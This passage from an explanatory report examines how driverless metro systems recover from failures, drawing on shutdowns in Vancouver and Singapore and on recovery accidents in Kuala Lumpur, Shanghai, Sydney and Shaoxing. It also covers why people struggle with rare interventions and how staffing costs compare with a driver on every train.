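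Staff began entering the trains again at 8:15 pm and finished at 10:33, almost six hours after the first alarm. Finding and repairing the fault took about half of that time, and more attendants could not have shortened that work. Re-entry took 138 minutes, long enough to enter 14 to 28 trains one after another at 5 to 10 minutes each.

Passengers waited much longer for help than they would have with a single failed train. The first attendant reached a stopped train at 5:02 pm, 24 minutes after the failure. The last passengers left the affected trains at 6:38 pm.

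### Vancouver, July 21, 2014

The second shutdown began in the building that housed the control center, where an electrician was preparing the panel that distributed its backup power for a new line. The work wasn't urgent, but no procedure prohibited it while trains were running. At 12:12 pm the electrician, who was alone and using an uninsulated screwdriver, accidentally caused a short circuit that tripped a breaker. The control room lost its radio, telephones, cameras, lights and most of its monitors.

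The trains kept running because another breaker still supplied the computers that controlled them. One monitor with its own backup power showed them moving. But the staff handling the emergency assumed the whole system had stopped, and they had no quick way to check. The vice president who knew the equipment best was at lunch, and nobody could get through because the phones were dead.

At 12:25 pm, staff turned the panel's main switch off and on again because they believed this couldn't make the service worse. Doing so cut power to all four central computers, and every train stopped where it was. If the staff had known that trains were still running, they could have used a controlled stop, in which the software first brings every train to a station so that passengers can get off.

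The panel had no labels showing which equipment each circuit supplied and no lights showing which breaker had tripped. McNeil Management Services concluded that a list of the equipment beside each breaker would have made the tripped circuit obvious. When the control room could no longer monitor the line, the people deciding what to do lacked this basic information, so they shut down the whole line.

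The computers were working again by 1:13 pm, but staff needed until 5:17 to return nearly 60 trains to service. After the first shutdown, they had found a way to cut re-entry from 10 minutes per train to 5. For 58 trains handled one after another, the clearing formula gives 4 hours 50 minutes at the new rate and more than nine and a half hours at the old one. The actual time was just over four hours, so some of the work probably overlapped.

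SkyTrain had an earlier, smaller failure in October 2008, when a faulty motor caused one train to lose contact with the central computer and the problem spread to 16 others. An attendant had to board each train and re-enter it into the system, according to TransLink's *About the SkyTrain disruption this morning* (2008). The disruption lasted two hours, an average of about seven minutes per train.

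### Only one train at a time

SkyTrain's Line of Sight Operating Rule, which allowed staff to drive only one train manually at a time, made both July shutdowns last longer for passengers. The rule prevents collisions between manually driven trains, and it causes no delay when only one train has failed. But when the whole line stopped, an attendant who was on board and ready to drive a train to a platform could still have to wait for a colleague elsewhere to finish moving another.

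McNeil Management Services estimated that when trains run close together, nearly half will be at platforms when the line stops. With 58 trains in service, about 30 would be stuck between stations. If each took five minutes to drive to a platform and they moved one at a time, the last would arrive after two and a half hours. With ten moving at a time, it could take 15 minutes. The real saving would be smaller, because trains stuck behind one another have to wait for a free platform.

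SkyTrain could also have made better use of its staff. Many attendants who reached the stations stayed there to help passengers off trains at the platforms, though those passengers could get off by themselves. This left trains between stations without staff. Transit security staff went to the bus stops. At that time only attendants could help passengers walk along the track, so other employees couldn't take their place.

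Even with better priorities, SkyTrain would still have had too few attendants. It had 40 to 45, but would have needed 63 to put one at each of the 33 stations and on each of the 30 trains between stations.

### How walkouts spread the shutdown

Passengers stuck on a stopped train for long enough may start to leave without permission or help, which is called self-evacuation. On SkyTrain they could force the doors and step onto a walkway beside the track. The tracks have live power rails, and other trains might start moving, so controllers have to cut the power to that section as soon as they suspect somebody is outside.

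The power cut stops every other train in the section, including any that an attendant was about to drive to a station. It also turns off lights and ventilation. On both July days the temperature outside was above 20°C. SkyTrain's older cars had no air conditioning, and the newer ones lost theirs when the power went off. As the trains became hotter and darker, more passengers had a reason to leave. Before controllers could restore the power, staff had to confirm that nobody was left on the track.

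A delay of 5 to 10 minutes can therefore grow into hours. McNeil Management Services found that passengers walking out of one train can delay normal service by more than an hour. The British principles would not prevent this. To protect people on the track, they too require the power to go off when passengers force a door, which keeps everyone else in the section waiting.

Controllers also had to act without knowing what was happening. On July 17 they could see that doors had opened but had no cameras to show whether anyone had climbed out, so they had to assume people had. On July 21 the door alarms stopped working, and controllers cut power to the whole system. Clearing all the trains and checking the entire track took three hours.

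Walking may have been a sensible choice for the people who left. Some who stayed aboard on July 17 waited nearly two hours, while a station might have been only a few minutes away on foot. Nobody was hurt in either shutdown, and people generally kept to the walkways. Their decision to leave mainly affected passengers on other trains, whom they could not see. Passengers who are asked to be patient are unlikely to wait for long if they don't know when help will come.

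Passengers' experience of one shutdown can also make the next one harder to manage. By November 2014, passengers were forcing doors less than five minutes after a train stopped, according to Ian Jarvis, then TransLink's chief executive, in the Cloverdale Reporter. The review's 20-minute target for reaching a stopped train was based on the assumption that passengers would wait about 30 minutes. If many leave within five minutes, no realistic number of roving attendants can reach them first.

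### The remedies and their cost

The review made 20 recommendations. The table shows those most relevant to a full stop, with the review's cost estimates. The last column comes from *Making progress on improving the reliability of SkyTrain* (Pachal, 2016), a blog post on a progress report to TransLink's board.

| Remedy | Effect | Estimated cost | Progress by June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic restart | Less time per train | C$5 million | Preparing the business case |
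| Several manual movements at once | More teams working in parallel | Nominal | Completed |
| Backup power and other duplicate systems | Fewer full stops | C$5 million | Draft feasibility study completed |
| No work on critical equipment during service | Fewer full stops | Nominal | Completed |
| Faster staff response | Earlier help, more teams | C$1 million a year | Completed, with 30 extra part-time staff at peak times |

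Automatic restart would let the central computers locate the trains again without an attendant driving each one to an entry point. SkyTrain left this function out when it upgraded its control system in 1994. The separate Canada Line has had it since opening in 2009. Jarvis said TransLink had considered it before and the technology had since improved significantly, according to Global News' *Report finds $71 million needed to improve SkyTrain system, communication*. The review's estimate for installation was three years.

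Automatic restart would do little for passengers while a central computer was broken, as it was for three hours on July 17. It also couldn't move trains while people were on the track. The line would still need staff to reach the trains quickly and keep passengers from leaving them.

TransLink accepted all the recommendations, which were estimated to cost C$71 million in total. Of this, C$30 million was for better announcements and for signs and speakers at station entrances, three times as much as for automatic restart and duplicate systems combined. The review had found that passengers could barely hear announcements on many trains. On July 17, TransLink had kept promising an update in another 15 minutes. Afterward it started making announcements as soon as a delay began and then every two or three minutes, although the review warned that repeating a standard message would soon annoy people.

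Better information also matters because buses can't replace a metro. A full SkyTrain carries up to 500 people, the same number as ten buses. The regional bus company typically had about 20 spare buses in the rush hour, enough for only two full trainloads per trip, and they might take more than an hour to arrive.

### What later shutdowns showed

At 4:10 pm on June 9, 2015, an electrical fault in one car's motor produced interference that traveled along the power rails and disrupted the control cables several kilometers away. Nineteen trains lost communication and braked to a stop. TransLink's *June 9, 2015 SkyTrain disruption update* (2015) reports that 60 attendants worked on trains and at stations, and full service returned at 6:45 pm.

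Staff reached 15 of the 19 trains within 20 minutes, according to Daily Hive's *TransLink apologizes for SkyTrain shutdown, response gets a 'C' grade* (2017), whereas the year before, even the first train had waited 24 minutes. Passengers forced the doors on three of the four trains that staff hadn't reached. This suggests that passengers are less likely to walk out if an attendant arrives early, although the three trains were all near one station, so passengers may also have copied one another.

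TransLink estimated that the walkouts added an hour to the recovery. Attendants had driven 17 trains to stations within about an hour and a half, CTV News reported, but they couldn't bring trains through a section with people on the track.

Gary McNeil, who had led the review, gave the response a "C". He saw a marked improvement because the recovery took about two hours, compared with six in July 2014. That comparison makes the new arrangements look better than they were, because three of those six hours were spent repairing a central computer, and on July 21, 2014, staff had three times as many trains to recover. The June 2015 shutdown lasted about eight minutes per stopped train, compared with about five on July 21, 2014. Without the hour that TransLink attributed to walkouts, the 2015 figure would also be five. Staff were clearly reaching passengers sooner, but the times don't show that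 they were restoring the line any faster.

On October 24, 2015, a power surge affected another 19 trains, 12 of them between stations. TransLink sent an attendant to drive each one to the nearest station, and the disruption lasted about two and a quarter hours, according to TransLink's *Cause of Expo Line service disruption still being determined* (2015). In March 2021, a "computer issue" stopped most of the Expo Line shortly after 7 am. Daily Hive's *Most of SkyTrain Expo Line is not operational due to "computer issue"* (2021) reports that TransLink had resolved it by 8:45. These shutdowns were all much shorter than the five or six hours of July 2014, but their causes and size differed too much to credit any one remedy for the difference.

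An automatic restart can't fix failures that need physical repairs. On January 14, 2026, the Canada Line was disrupted for about 14 hours, according to Daily Hive's *SkyTrain's Canada Line service disruption ends after 14 hours* (2026). Communications cables that the automated trains depended on had failed, and technicians had to replace them. But the line never closed completely. The operator ran separate services at either end and a shuttle train between them, so passengers could still travel if they changed trains twice. More than 50,000 people use the affected section on an average weekday.

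### When the backup fails too

In Singapore in August 2025, as in Vancouver's second shutdown, one fault disabled both the normal power supply and its backup. The North East Line and the Sengkang-Punggol light rail network, both driverless, drew power from a substation with two switchboards, each of which was the other's backup.

On August 12, a piece of equipment in the second switchboard failed and caused a surge of current. A fuse blew, as it should have, but a loose cable was touching a metal panel, so current kept flowing around the fuse. The surge damaged the second switchboard. The first switchboard was linked to it and disconnected itself to avoid damage. Parts of both railways lost power, according to a joint statement by the operator and Singapore's transport regulator, the Land Transport Authority (2025).

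The failure affected 11 of the North East Line's 17 stations from 11:00 am. The operator reopened part of the closed section at 12:50 pm and the rest at 2:10 pm, according to SBS Transit's *Train Service resumed on North East Line while recovery works continue* (2025). The light rail network took longer because engineers first had to make sure it was safe to turn the power back on.

Three days later, a cable fault cut the power to the entire light rail network. The second switchboard could normally have supplied backup power, but it was still under repair. Ten trains stalled and all 29 stations lost service for two hours, Mothership (2025) reported. Staff had to get every passenger off the trains before restoring service. They repaired the switchboard the next day.

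Averages can hide failures like these. Singapore measures reliability by the distance its metro trains run between delays of more than five minutes, which was about 1.7 million train-kilometers in the year to August 2025, against a government target of 1 million. But the acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, told parliament that this measure counts a complete stoppage the same as a small incident in which trains keep moving. It also changes sharply when failures are rare. One additional delay cut the figure for one line from 8 million to 4 million, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Oral Reply by Acting Minister for Transport to Parliamentary Questions* (2025).

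In September 2025, the government set up a Rail Reliability Taskforce after 15 disruptions in less than three months, on lines with and without drivers. In the official list, reproduced on the transport website Land Transport Guru, 11 of the 15 disruptions began in shared equipment, such as power supplies, signaling and track switches, and four began with a fault on a single train. On one line with drivers, signaling lost power because a component failed in the unit meant to prevent power interruptions.

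On September 17, the central signaling servers of the driverless Thomson-East Coast Line failed and needed a restart. Staff drove the trains manually in the meantime, so passengers could still travel, but more slowly. SkyTrain could not have done this in 2014, because it allowed only one manual movement at a time.

The task force found that the disruptions had unrelated causes. Most of its recommendations concern prevention and upkeep, such as renewing power, signaling and trains sooner, monitoring equipment more closely, keeping more spare parts and training staff. Others would limit the effects of a fault or speed up recovery. The Land Transport Authority plans to strengthen the North East Line's power supply and may build a separate backup connection. It will also study a bypass that would let staff drive a train as far as the next station, at a proposed limit of 18 km/h, after a signaling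 fault that now stops it completely, according to the Land Transport Authority's *LTA and Rail Operators Will Progressively Implement Rail Reliability Taskforce Recommendations* (2026). Future trains may carry batteries that can move them to a station if outside power fails. Batteries would be especially useful when the whole line stops, because every train could leave the tunnel without waiting for a repair if its controls still worked and a platform was free.

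### Planning to evacuate every train

The evacuation plan that the Office of Rail and Road requires must include arrangements for communicating with passengers, as well as timings. It should also keep people from spending long periods on a stationary train. The plan may involve moving them to a station, a safe place on the line or another train.

An operator that plans only for a single failed train may greatly underestimate how long it takes to evacuate many. Suppose 30 trains are stuck between stations, each evacuation takes a team of three people 20 minutes, and 45 staff are available. The 15 teams would need 40 minutes, plus the time to reach the trains and move between them. If only five teams were close enough to help, the evacuations alone would take two hours.

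Moving passengers to another train avoids a walk along the track but isn't always quick. When a damaged power collector stopped a SkyTrain in November 2015, an attendant reached it within minutes. Staff turned off the power, secured the train and brought a second one alongside. Everyone was off within an hour, according to TransLink's *November 24, 2015 SkyTrain disruption* (2015). This method needs a working train for every failed one, so it would be of little use if the whole fleet had stopped.

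Operators also have to plan for passengers who leave a train without help from staff, which UITP calls "spontaneous evacuation". UITP has published a collection of its members' experiences on GoA4 lines, covering regulations, procedures and communication with passengers. Vancouver's experience suggests preparing the track as well as the staff. Both July shutdowns happened in daylight, but the review recommended C$5 million of low-level lighting along the walkway edge in case passengers have to leave a train in the dark.

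Drills can show whether a plan's timings are realistic. Singapore has held exercises for rail disruptions since 2012, and its task force wants future ones to include the new recovery measures and more volunteer passengers. Volunteers can test whether the signs and instructions make sense, but they know the emergency isn't real, so passengers in a real one will probably start forcing the doors sooner than volunteers do in a drill.

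## How accidents have happened during recovery

When an attendant drives a failed train by hand, its safety can depend on what the attendant and the controller tell each other. A mistake at this stage led to a head-on collision on an unattended line in Kuala Lumpur in 2021.

### Kuala Lumpur, May 24, 2021

The Kelana Jaya Line runs driverless trains through a tunnel under the city center. At 6:26 pm, one of the two on-board control computers on Train 40 failed. Staff emptied the train at the next station, and it set off for the depot under automatic control, using the second computer. At 8:13 pm that computer failed too. The train lost contact with the control center and, as designed, stopped between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations. This account comes from Mohsen's *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (2021), which reports a press conference by Wee Ka Siong, then the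 transport minister, on a government committee's findings.

An attendant, whom the operator calls a hostler, had to reset both computers and drive the train south to Dang Wangi, where it could return to automatic control. Meanwhile, controllers held Train 81, with 213 passengers, at KLCC. They used a manual route reservation, which protects a train that the automatic system isn't controlling.

The attendant drove north instead, back toward KLCC. The rules required regular reports of the track section number, but the attendant made none and the controllers didn't ask for any. According to Malay Mail, the controllers held Train 81 for about ten minutes, then let it go. Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) reports that Train 81 had received inaccurate information that Train 40 had departed. The trains collided at 8:33 pm.

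| Point in the sequence | What went wrong | Check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| First computer fails | The train continued with no backup | Park the train at the nearest siding, or put an attendant aboard |
| Attendant is about to drive | The train was set to go north | Attendant and controller confirm the direction before it moves |
| Train 40 is moving | Nobody gave or requested section numbers | Controller stops the train if a report is missing |
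| Controller is about to lift the reservation | Nobody verified where Train 40 was | Keep the reservation until Train 40 is back under automatic control |
| Train 81 is about to leave | The signaling let it enter the tunnel | Trackside equipment detects Train 40 without help from its computers |

The first check might only have shortened the delay, but any of the other four would have prevented the collision. Keeping the reservation in place was the most dependable check open to the controllers, because it would have worked whichever way the attendant drove. The last check is inferred from the committee's advice to make trains that have lost contact detectable from a distance.

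Spoken position reports are a weak substitute for signaling, even when staff make them. The controller can locate a train from one section number but needs two to work out its direction. If a train is moving at 20 km/h and the attendant reports every two minutes, the train can be almost 670 m past its last reported position.

The accounts differ on some of the times. WapCar's *MOT neglect of SOPs the cause of LRT train headon collision* puts the first fault at about 6:42 pm, not 6:26. Rozaidee's *Land Public Transport Agency Reveals Complete Timeline Of The LRT Train Crash* (2021) gives an early timeline from the transport regulator, in which the train stopped at 8:21 pm. The committee's time of 8:13 is more plausible, because 8:21 would have left only 12 minutes for the reset, the drive and the release of Train 81.

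The injury figures vary more. The usual count is 47 serious and 166 minor injuries, which add up to the number of passengers on Train 81. Malay Mail reported more than 60 serious injuries, while Mohsen reported that 64 people went to the hospital and described only the six in intensive care as seriously hurt. The sources probably define a serious injury differently.

### Who was to blame, and what the committee recommended

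The Nation's *LRT train mishap* (2021) reports that, the day after the collision, Wee blamed the attendant for driving the wrong way. The committee later found that the control center had also missed critical procedures. Norlia Noah, chief executive of the line's owner, Prasarana, said both sides had followed the procedures at first but dropped them under pressure from poor radio signals and delays, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Poor signal, delays pushed LRT driver to ignore SOPs* (2021). Wee also said that conditions in the tunnel might have kept the attendant from identifying the section numbers. Even a well-trained attendant needs readable markers and a working radio link to report a position.

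The committee made 23 recommendations. The table combines the summary in New Straits Times' *Systemic upgrade of LRT underway* (2021) with the deadlines in Selangor Journal's *LRT train collision* (2021).

| Deadline | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Within 3 months (5) | Two attendants on manually driven trains in tunnels, one of them checking safety and compliance; stronger lights; checklists for attendants and controllers; a committee to audit track markers; regular safety reports to senior management |
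| 3 to 6 months (11) | Evaluate the procedures for manual driving in tunnels; evaluate communication systems; improve control-center procedures; review procedures for normal, degraded and emergency running; make managers more accountable; make communication plans clear to all staff; revise rule books and manuals; analyze safety-critical jobs; improve procedures for switching track power on and off; audit safety and emergency equipment; assess the risks of the radio link between attendants and controllers |
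| More than 6 months (7) | Refresher training and recertification; simulations of existing and revised procedures; a reliability and safety study of all equipment; better remote detection of trains that have lost contact; a "hot button" to simplify control of trains in critical situations; a risk assessment of the poles in train vestibules; a stronger enforcement division at the regulator |

Most of these concern procedures, training and audits. Only the lights, the remote detection and the hot button directly require new or better equipment, and the last two have the longest deadline.

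Prasarana also limited manually driven trains to 20 km/h, required the attendant and controller to confirm a train's direction, and added buffer zones that keep other trains farther away. By September 2021, it had completed the five short-term measures and 73% of the work on the medium-term ones, according to Bernama's *Improvement of LRT operations* (2021). The next year, Free Malaysia Today's *Probe on train collision completed, AGC to decide next step, says Wee* (2022) reported that Prasarana was planning digital radio and cameras in its control centers. The transport ministry had allocated RM450 million for the improvements.

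Rosli Azad Khan, a transport consultant, said the report on the LRT crash hadn't established exactly what went wrong and that the public needed to know which protocols staff had ignored (Free Malaysia Today, *Report on LRT crash not deep enough, says expert*, 2021). The regulator completed a separate investigation and sent its report to the Attorney-General's Chambers in April 2022.

### Sydney's open door

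Manual intervention can also defeat the protection on an otherwise working train. On April 2, 2025, a packed Sydney metro train ran from Chatswood to Crows Nest in the morning peak with a door open. The operator, Metro Trains Sydney, identified the fault at 8:01 am, and the control center tried and failed to fix it remotely. It then told two employees on the train to close the door by hand. They stood beside the open doorway and kept passengers back until the next station, where the door closed and the operator withdrew the train. This account comes from Daniel Williams, the operator's chief executive, as reported in O'Sullivan's *Metro passengers left hanging on as door stays open on driverless train* (2025).

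Williams did not explain why the train could move. Peter Regan, chief executive of Sydney Metro, the state agency responsible for the line, said that staff had manually overridden the door without fully following the procedure, so it wasn't secure. Such an override presumably excludes the door from the departure check on the assumption that someone has already locked it shut. City Hub's *Sydney Metro Testing Begins in South-West as Door Incident Triggers Safety Review* also reports that Regan said the control center applied the emergency brakes. This is hard to reconcile with the train continuing to Crows Nest, unless the brakes came on before the override.

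Toby Warnes, secretary of the Rail, Tram and Bus Union, said that the two employees "were put at incredible risk" and that passengers were lucky to have someone qualified aboard, according to IBTimes AU's *Sydney Metro Train Door Malfunction Leaves Passengers Stunned, Sparking Safety Concerns* (2025). His remark supports having more staff on trains, but the demand reported by City Hub was to stop the metro until safety measures were in place. The state premier, Chris Minns, refused and called the incident a "glitch".

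The incident doesn't clearly support either side of the staffing debate. The employees protected passengers from the open door, but the train would probably not have moved if nobody had been aboard to override it. If the fault appeared while the train was still at Chatswood, as O'Sullivan's account suggests, staff could have unloaded the train there. That would have put a peak-hour trainload of passengers on the platform, with another train due in four minutes.

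Railway Supply's *Sydney Metro safety faces scrutiny after open door incident* reports that the train ran with its door open for two minutes and that the transport minister, John Graham, denied timetable pressure was behind the incident. The national rail safety regulator was investigating on April 11, according to the firefighters' union newsletter, FBEU's *Safety Failures on Sydney Metro* (2025). The regulator appears not to have published its findings, so the explanation rests on statements by people with an interest in the outcome.

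### Running trains by telephone

On September 27, 2011, construction at a station on Shanghai's Line 10 cut the power to the signaling. The line's trains still had drivers, and controllers began directing the trains by telephone. Shine's *Human error blamed for Metro crash* explains that, under this method, a train may continue only after the one in front has left the section between two stations.

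About 40 minutes after the power failed, staff sent a train toward another that was standing in the tunnel between Yuyuan and Laoximen stations. The driver saw the stationary train and braked, but hit it at 35 km/h. Investigators found that the dispatcher had given the order without knowing exactly where the trains were, and that station staff had broken the rules by accepting it. The crash injured 295 people, according to Wu's *Negligence cited in subway accident* (2011).

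The authorities punished 12 people, including the operator's chairman and president. The operator limited trains on the line to 45 km/h until it had inspected the equipment, and doubled the staff in key jobs such as driving and dispatching, Shine reported.

A similar failure on an Osaka subway line ended without a collision. On March 15, 2010, a train with a driver stopped 17 m after leaving a station because its automatic train protection had applied the brakes. The control center told the driver to switch off the protection and continue, but didn't introduce a substitute procedure to keep other trains out of the way, as it should have. At the Kadoma-minami terminus, the train entered the track where its replacement train was standing. The driver made an emergency stop about 60 m short of it, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board.

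### Shaoxing, September 13, 2025

Staff can also walk out of the area that the signaling protects. In Shaoxing in eastern China, a train in fully automatic mode killed three cleaners and seriously injured a fourth on a GoA4 line. No train had failed. The cleaners had finished cleaning one parked train, and an attendant was supposed to lead them to another on a nearby storage track. The official account is *绍兴市“9·13”轨道交通2号线列车撞击事故调查报告* (2025), by the Zhejiang provincial government's investigation team (浙江省人民政府事故调查组).

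At 23:21:31, station staff activated the protection for both storage tracks, which stops automatic trains inside the area from moving and keeps others out. But the cleaners walked around a dividing wall and onto the main line, where they had no protection. The attendant followed them but made no effective attempt to stop them and did not call the controller, who released an empty train toward them at 23:24:05. An attendant on that train saw people ahead at 23:25:06 and pressed the emergency button within two seconds. The train hit the cleaners about five seconds after it began to brake.

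The investigators found nothing wrong with the signaling. The official walking route was between 30 and 86 cm wide and contained cables, electrical boxes and spare rails. Staff had therefore grown used to asking for protection on the main line and walking there, but on this occasion they walked there without asking for protection.

### Why people struggle with rare interventions

Lisanne Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes the underlying problem in industrial control, and the same problem applies to metros. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate, which usually include taking over when the automation fails.

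Skills fade with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may be out of practice when it stops. The operator also needs time to work out what state the process is in, and the task may be harder than ordinary manual control because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which needs human help least often, may require the most investment in training.

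Suppose a metro has 100 attendants and two manual recoveries a week. Each attendant then drives a failed train about once a year. If better maintenance halves the number of failures, passengers benefit, but each attendant gets this practice only about once every two years.

Such skills are likely to fade for the reasons Bainbridge gave, but the accidents don't prove that they had. The public findings from Kuala Lumpur don't include how often the attendant had driven by hand. If both sides followed the procedures at first, as Norlia said, they must have known at least some of them. In Shanghai, the operator was worried about inexperience in key jobs after years of rapid growth, so some staff may never have learned the skills.

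The evidence is stronger for mistakes about where trains were. In Kuala Lumpur, Shanghai and Osaka, staff let a train proceed without making sure the track ahead was clear. A Beijing dispatcher made a similar mistake in December 2023, letting a train leave despite unresolved congestion ahead. Caixin's *Snow and Human Error Caused Beijing Subway Collision, Investigation Finds* (2024) reports that the collision left 130 people with fractures and that investigators also blamed the driver and poor preparation for snow.

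Pressure to restore service makes these mistakes more likely. A controller holding a train can see the delay grow, but cannot see the danger of releasing it if the other train has disappeared from the screen. Prasarana's chief executive acknowledged such pressure in Kuala Lumpur. Sydney's minister denied that there was any in Sydney, although staff there kept a defective train moving during the peak.

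### Drills and checklists

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that was impossible, practice on a simulator. Such practice can maintain a known skill, but no one can simulate an unforeseen fault.

After the collision, Prasarana increased its short emergency exercises and held them every Sunday evening. If two of the 100 attendants in the example drove a train in each exercise, each attendant would gain only about one extra drive a year. The operator didn't say in its announcement how many attendants take part or whether they drive.

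In Shaoxing, the attendant leading the cleaners had received special training twice, in December 2024 and February 2025, on what to do if someone strayed onto the track, including calling the controller immediately. Seven months after the second session, the attendant didn't call. The cleaners' training records all showed scores of 100, but other people had signed some of them for the cleaners. The Zhejiang investigators concluded that the cleaners' training was a formality.

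A checklist could help with the kind of omission seen in Kuala Lumpur, because people wouldn't have to remember a procedure they seldom use. Isham Ishak, who chaired the committee, said there should have been one, according to Selangor Journal. By September 2021 the attendants had checklists, but Bernama's progress report gives no evidence of their effect. A checklist would work best if the controller had to write down the failed train's position and direction before releasing another train. If the controller only had to tick a box to confirm that the track was clear, they could do so while wrongly believing it was.

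A second person is a less reliable safeguard than it might seem, because people who hear the same unclear message or stand in the same dark tunnel are likely to make the same mistake. Two people who each miss one error in 100 would both miss only one in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, but shared conditions make joint misses more frequent. In each of these accidents, more than one person could have stopped the sequence. Kuala Lumpur's second attendant may do better because checking is that person's specific job.

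### Technical locks and overrides

Equipment can enforce a rule even when people are tired or hurried. In Melbourne, passengers could force open the doors of moving Comeng trains, a 1980s model without effective door locks. After changes to the doors, there were no reports of forced doors from July 2025 to February 2026, according to the national regulator, ONRSR (2026). This evidence covers only eight months, and the locks restrain passengers, not staff with authority to override them.

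Automatic equipment also prevents fewer mistakes if staff can still work around it. Washington's metro had restored automatic door opening on all its lines by June 2024. The region's safety commission received 18 reports of improper door operation from January to mid-July 2025, compared with 10 in the same period of 2024. Some of the cases it investigated involved trains that should have been using the automatic doors, according to its *W 0384 W 0387* (2025). A person pressing a button to open the doors can be a direct cause. The mistakes clearly continued, though the counts don't show that automation made matters worse.

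Locks also have to cover the route people actually take. Shaoxing's designers planned for cleaners to leave one storage track by a staircase and enter the other through a door that opened only when that track's protection was active. In a later manual, the operator sent them along the track instead, where only a wall separated them from the main line.

In Kuala Lumpur, an effective lock would have prevented the controller from lifting the reservation until the signaling had located Train 40. The signaling can't rely on the train's own computers to locate the train, because their failure is the reason for the recovery. It needs a second source of location data, such as the axle counters used in Sydney.

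Metros need some overrides because some failed trains couldn't be moved without them. But an override can leave other protection in place, as restricted manual mode does by enforcing a speed limit. A door override could be designed to work only after a mechanical lock has closed. Prasarana announced its 20 km/h limit as an operating measure. If only the attendant applies it, it's another rule that the attendant can break under pressure.

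### How rare these accidents are

The Kuala Lumpur collision was the first on its line in 23 years. Nobody died in the Kuala Lumpur, Shanghai or Sydney cases. Vancouver's staff drove or re-entered roughly 120 trains by hand during the shutdowns between 2008 and 2015, apparently without a collision.

People don't cause all the accidents. The Kanazawa train hit the buffer before anyone could intervene. Faulty logic in new signaling software caused a 2017 collision between two trains at Singapore's Joo Koon station, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*.

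But a small number of accidents can still mean a high risk each time staff take over. Suppose the Kuala Lumpur line had one manual recovery a week for those 23 years and 500 automatic trips a day. One collision would mean a rate of about one in 1,200 recoveries, while automatic trains would have made more than 4 million trips. These volumes are assumed, but recoveries are so much rarer than normal trips that the contrast would remain even if the real volumes were very different.

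Vancouver's record isn't long enough to rule out such a risk. With no collisions in 120 independent movements, the true rate could still be as high as one collision in 40 movements, at the 95% confidence level. In July 2014, staff also had few opportunities to cause a collision between trains, because the rules allowed only one manual movement at a time.

Near misses would give operators more cases to learn from, since they happen more often than collisions. In Japan, it counts as a serious incident when a train enters a section before staff have completed the procedure for reserving it. The Japan Transport Safety Board therefore investigated the Osaka case even though the trains did not collide.

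## Why the drivers went and the people on call stayed

Moving a failed train by hand is probably much riskier per trip than automatic running. Operators have still kept people on call to do it while removing the drivers who used to handle every train, mostly for economic reasons. Trains need driving every minute they run, so automating that work saves a lot of labor. Failures are rare and varied, and a few shared staff can usually deal with them for less than the cost of equipment that would do so automatically.

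### Constant work and rare work

On a closed line, a driver repeats a small set of actions all day. Engineers can specify these as a speed limit for each point on the track, a stopping mark at each platform and conditions for departure. In the earlier example of a 60-train line, each train had one 10-minute fault in 50 hours of running. An employee who stayed aboard only to deal with faults would be busy a third of 1% of the time.

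Failures are harder to specify, partly because passengers cause so many of them. Churchill (2012), who directed Line 1's conversion for the operator, RATP, reports in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* that people who got onto the track or blocked the doors accounted for 72% of the line's delays before the conversion. Platform doors prevent many of these incidents without anyone having to work out what a passenger is doing, but they can't help someone who has fainted. London Reconnections' *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* argues more broadly that human behavior is a more serious obstacle to unattended running than train control is.

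Watching the track is also much easier to automate on a closed line. The Tyne and Wear Metro in northeast England runs mostly at ground level and shares some of its track with main-line trains. In *Potential Benefits and Obstacles of Implementing Driverless Train Operation*, Powell, Fraszczyk and colleagues (2016) simulated automatic driving there and found that, together with new signaling, it could raise capacity significantly. They still judged the line a poor candidate for driverless trains because of the cost of securing the track and staying compatible with main-line traffic.

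### What a driver on every train costs

An operator has to employ several drivers per train because trains run most of the day and drivers need days off, leave and training. In 2010, Copenhagen's S-bane, a suburban rail network separate from the metro, had 524 drivers for 85 peak-hour trains, or about six per train. The Copenhagen metro's control room had about 30 employees for five posts, also about six per post.

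The table applies that ratio to a line with 60 trains and assumes each employee costs €60,000 a year. It compares having a driver on every train to having 20 roving attendants and five extra people in the control center.

| Arrangement | On duty | Employees | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver on every train | 60 | 360 | €21.6 million |
| Roving attendants | 20 | 120 | €7.2 million |
| Extra control-center staff | 5 | 30 | €1.8 million |
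| Attendants and control-center staff together | 25 | 150 | €9.0 million |

The shared staff cost €12.6 million a year less than the drivers, a saving of 58%, excluding equipment. The saving grows as trains are added. Ten more trains would need 60 more drivers, at €3.6 million a year, but perhaps no more attendants, since their number depends largely on the length of the line. With the same attendants covering more trains, however, a full stop would take longer to clear.

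Partial automation saves far less than full automation because a driver who only closes the doors and watches the track costs as much as one who does all the driving. Most of the saving therefore comes when the last onboard task is removed. Parsons' *Copenhagen S-Bane Automation Study*, written for the Danish transport ministry in 2010, shows this in the estimates below. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of the rows because of rounding.

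| Staff | Driver aboard, automatic driving | Attendant on every train | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers or attendants assigned to trains | 498 | 450 | 0 |
| Ticket inspectors | 196 | 89 | 0 |
| Mobile staff | 0 | 0 | 322 |
| Depot drivers | 115 | 117 | 104 |
| Fleet managers and information staff | 32 | 30 | 49 |
| Total | 841 | 685 | 476 |
| Cost per year (DKK million) | 404 | 335 | 193 |

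Replacing drivers with attendants would save DKK 69 million a year, and taking the attendants off the trains would save another 142 million. The mobile staff would also inspect tickets. Some of the saving comes from assuming that each of them would cost 25% less to employ than a driver.

Operators have reasons besides wages to remove drivers. RATP expected automation to cut undelivered service on Line 1 from 2.5% of the planned total to less than 0.5%, according to *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line* (Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues, 2012). It also expected to schedule extra service for an unexpected event in one hour instead of three months. Jean Castex, then RATP's chief executive, cited difficulty recruiting drivers among his reasons for automating Lines 7 and 8 next, according to Railway Gazette.

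### What metros have reported

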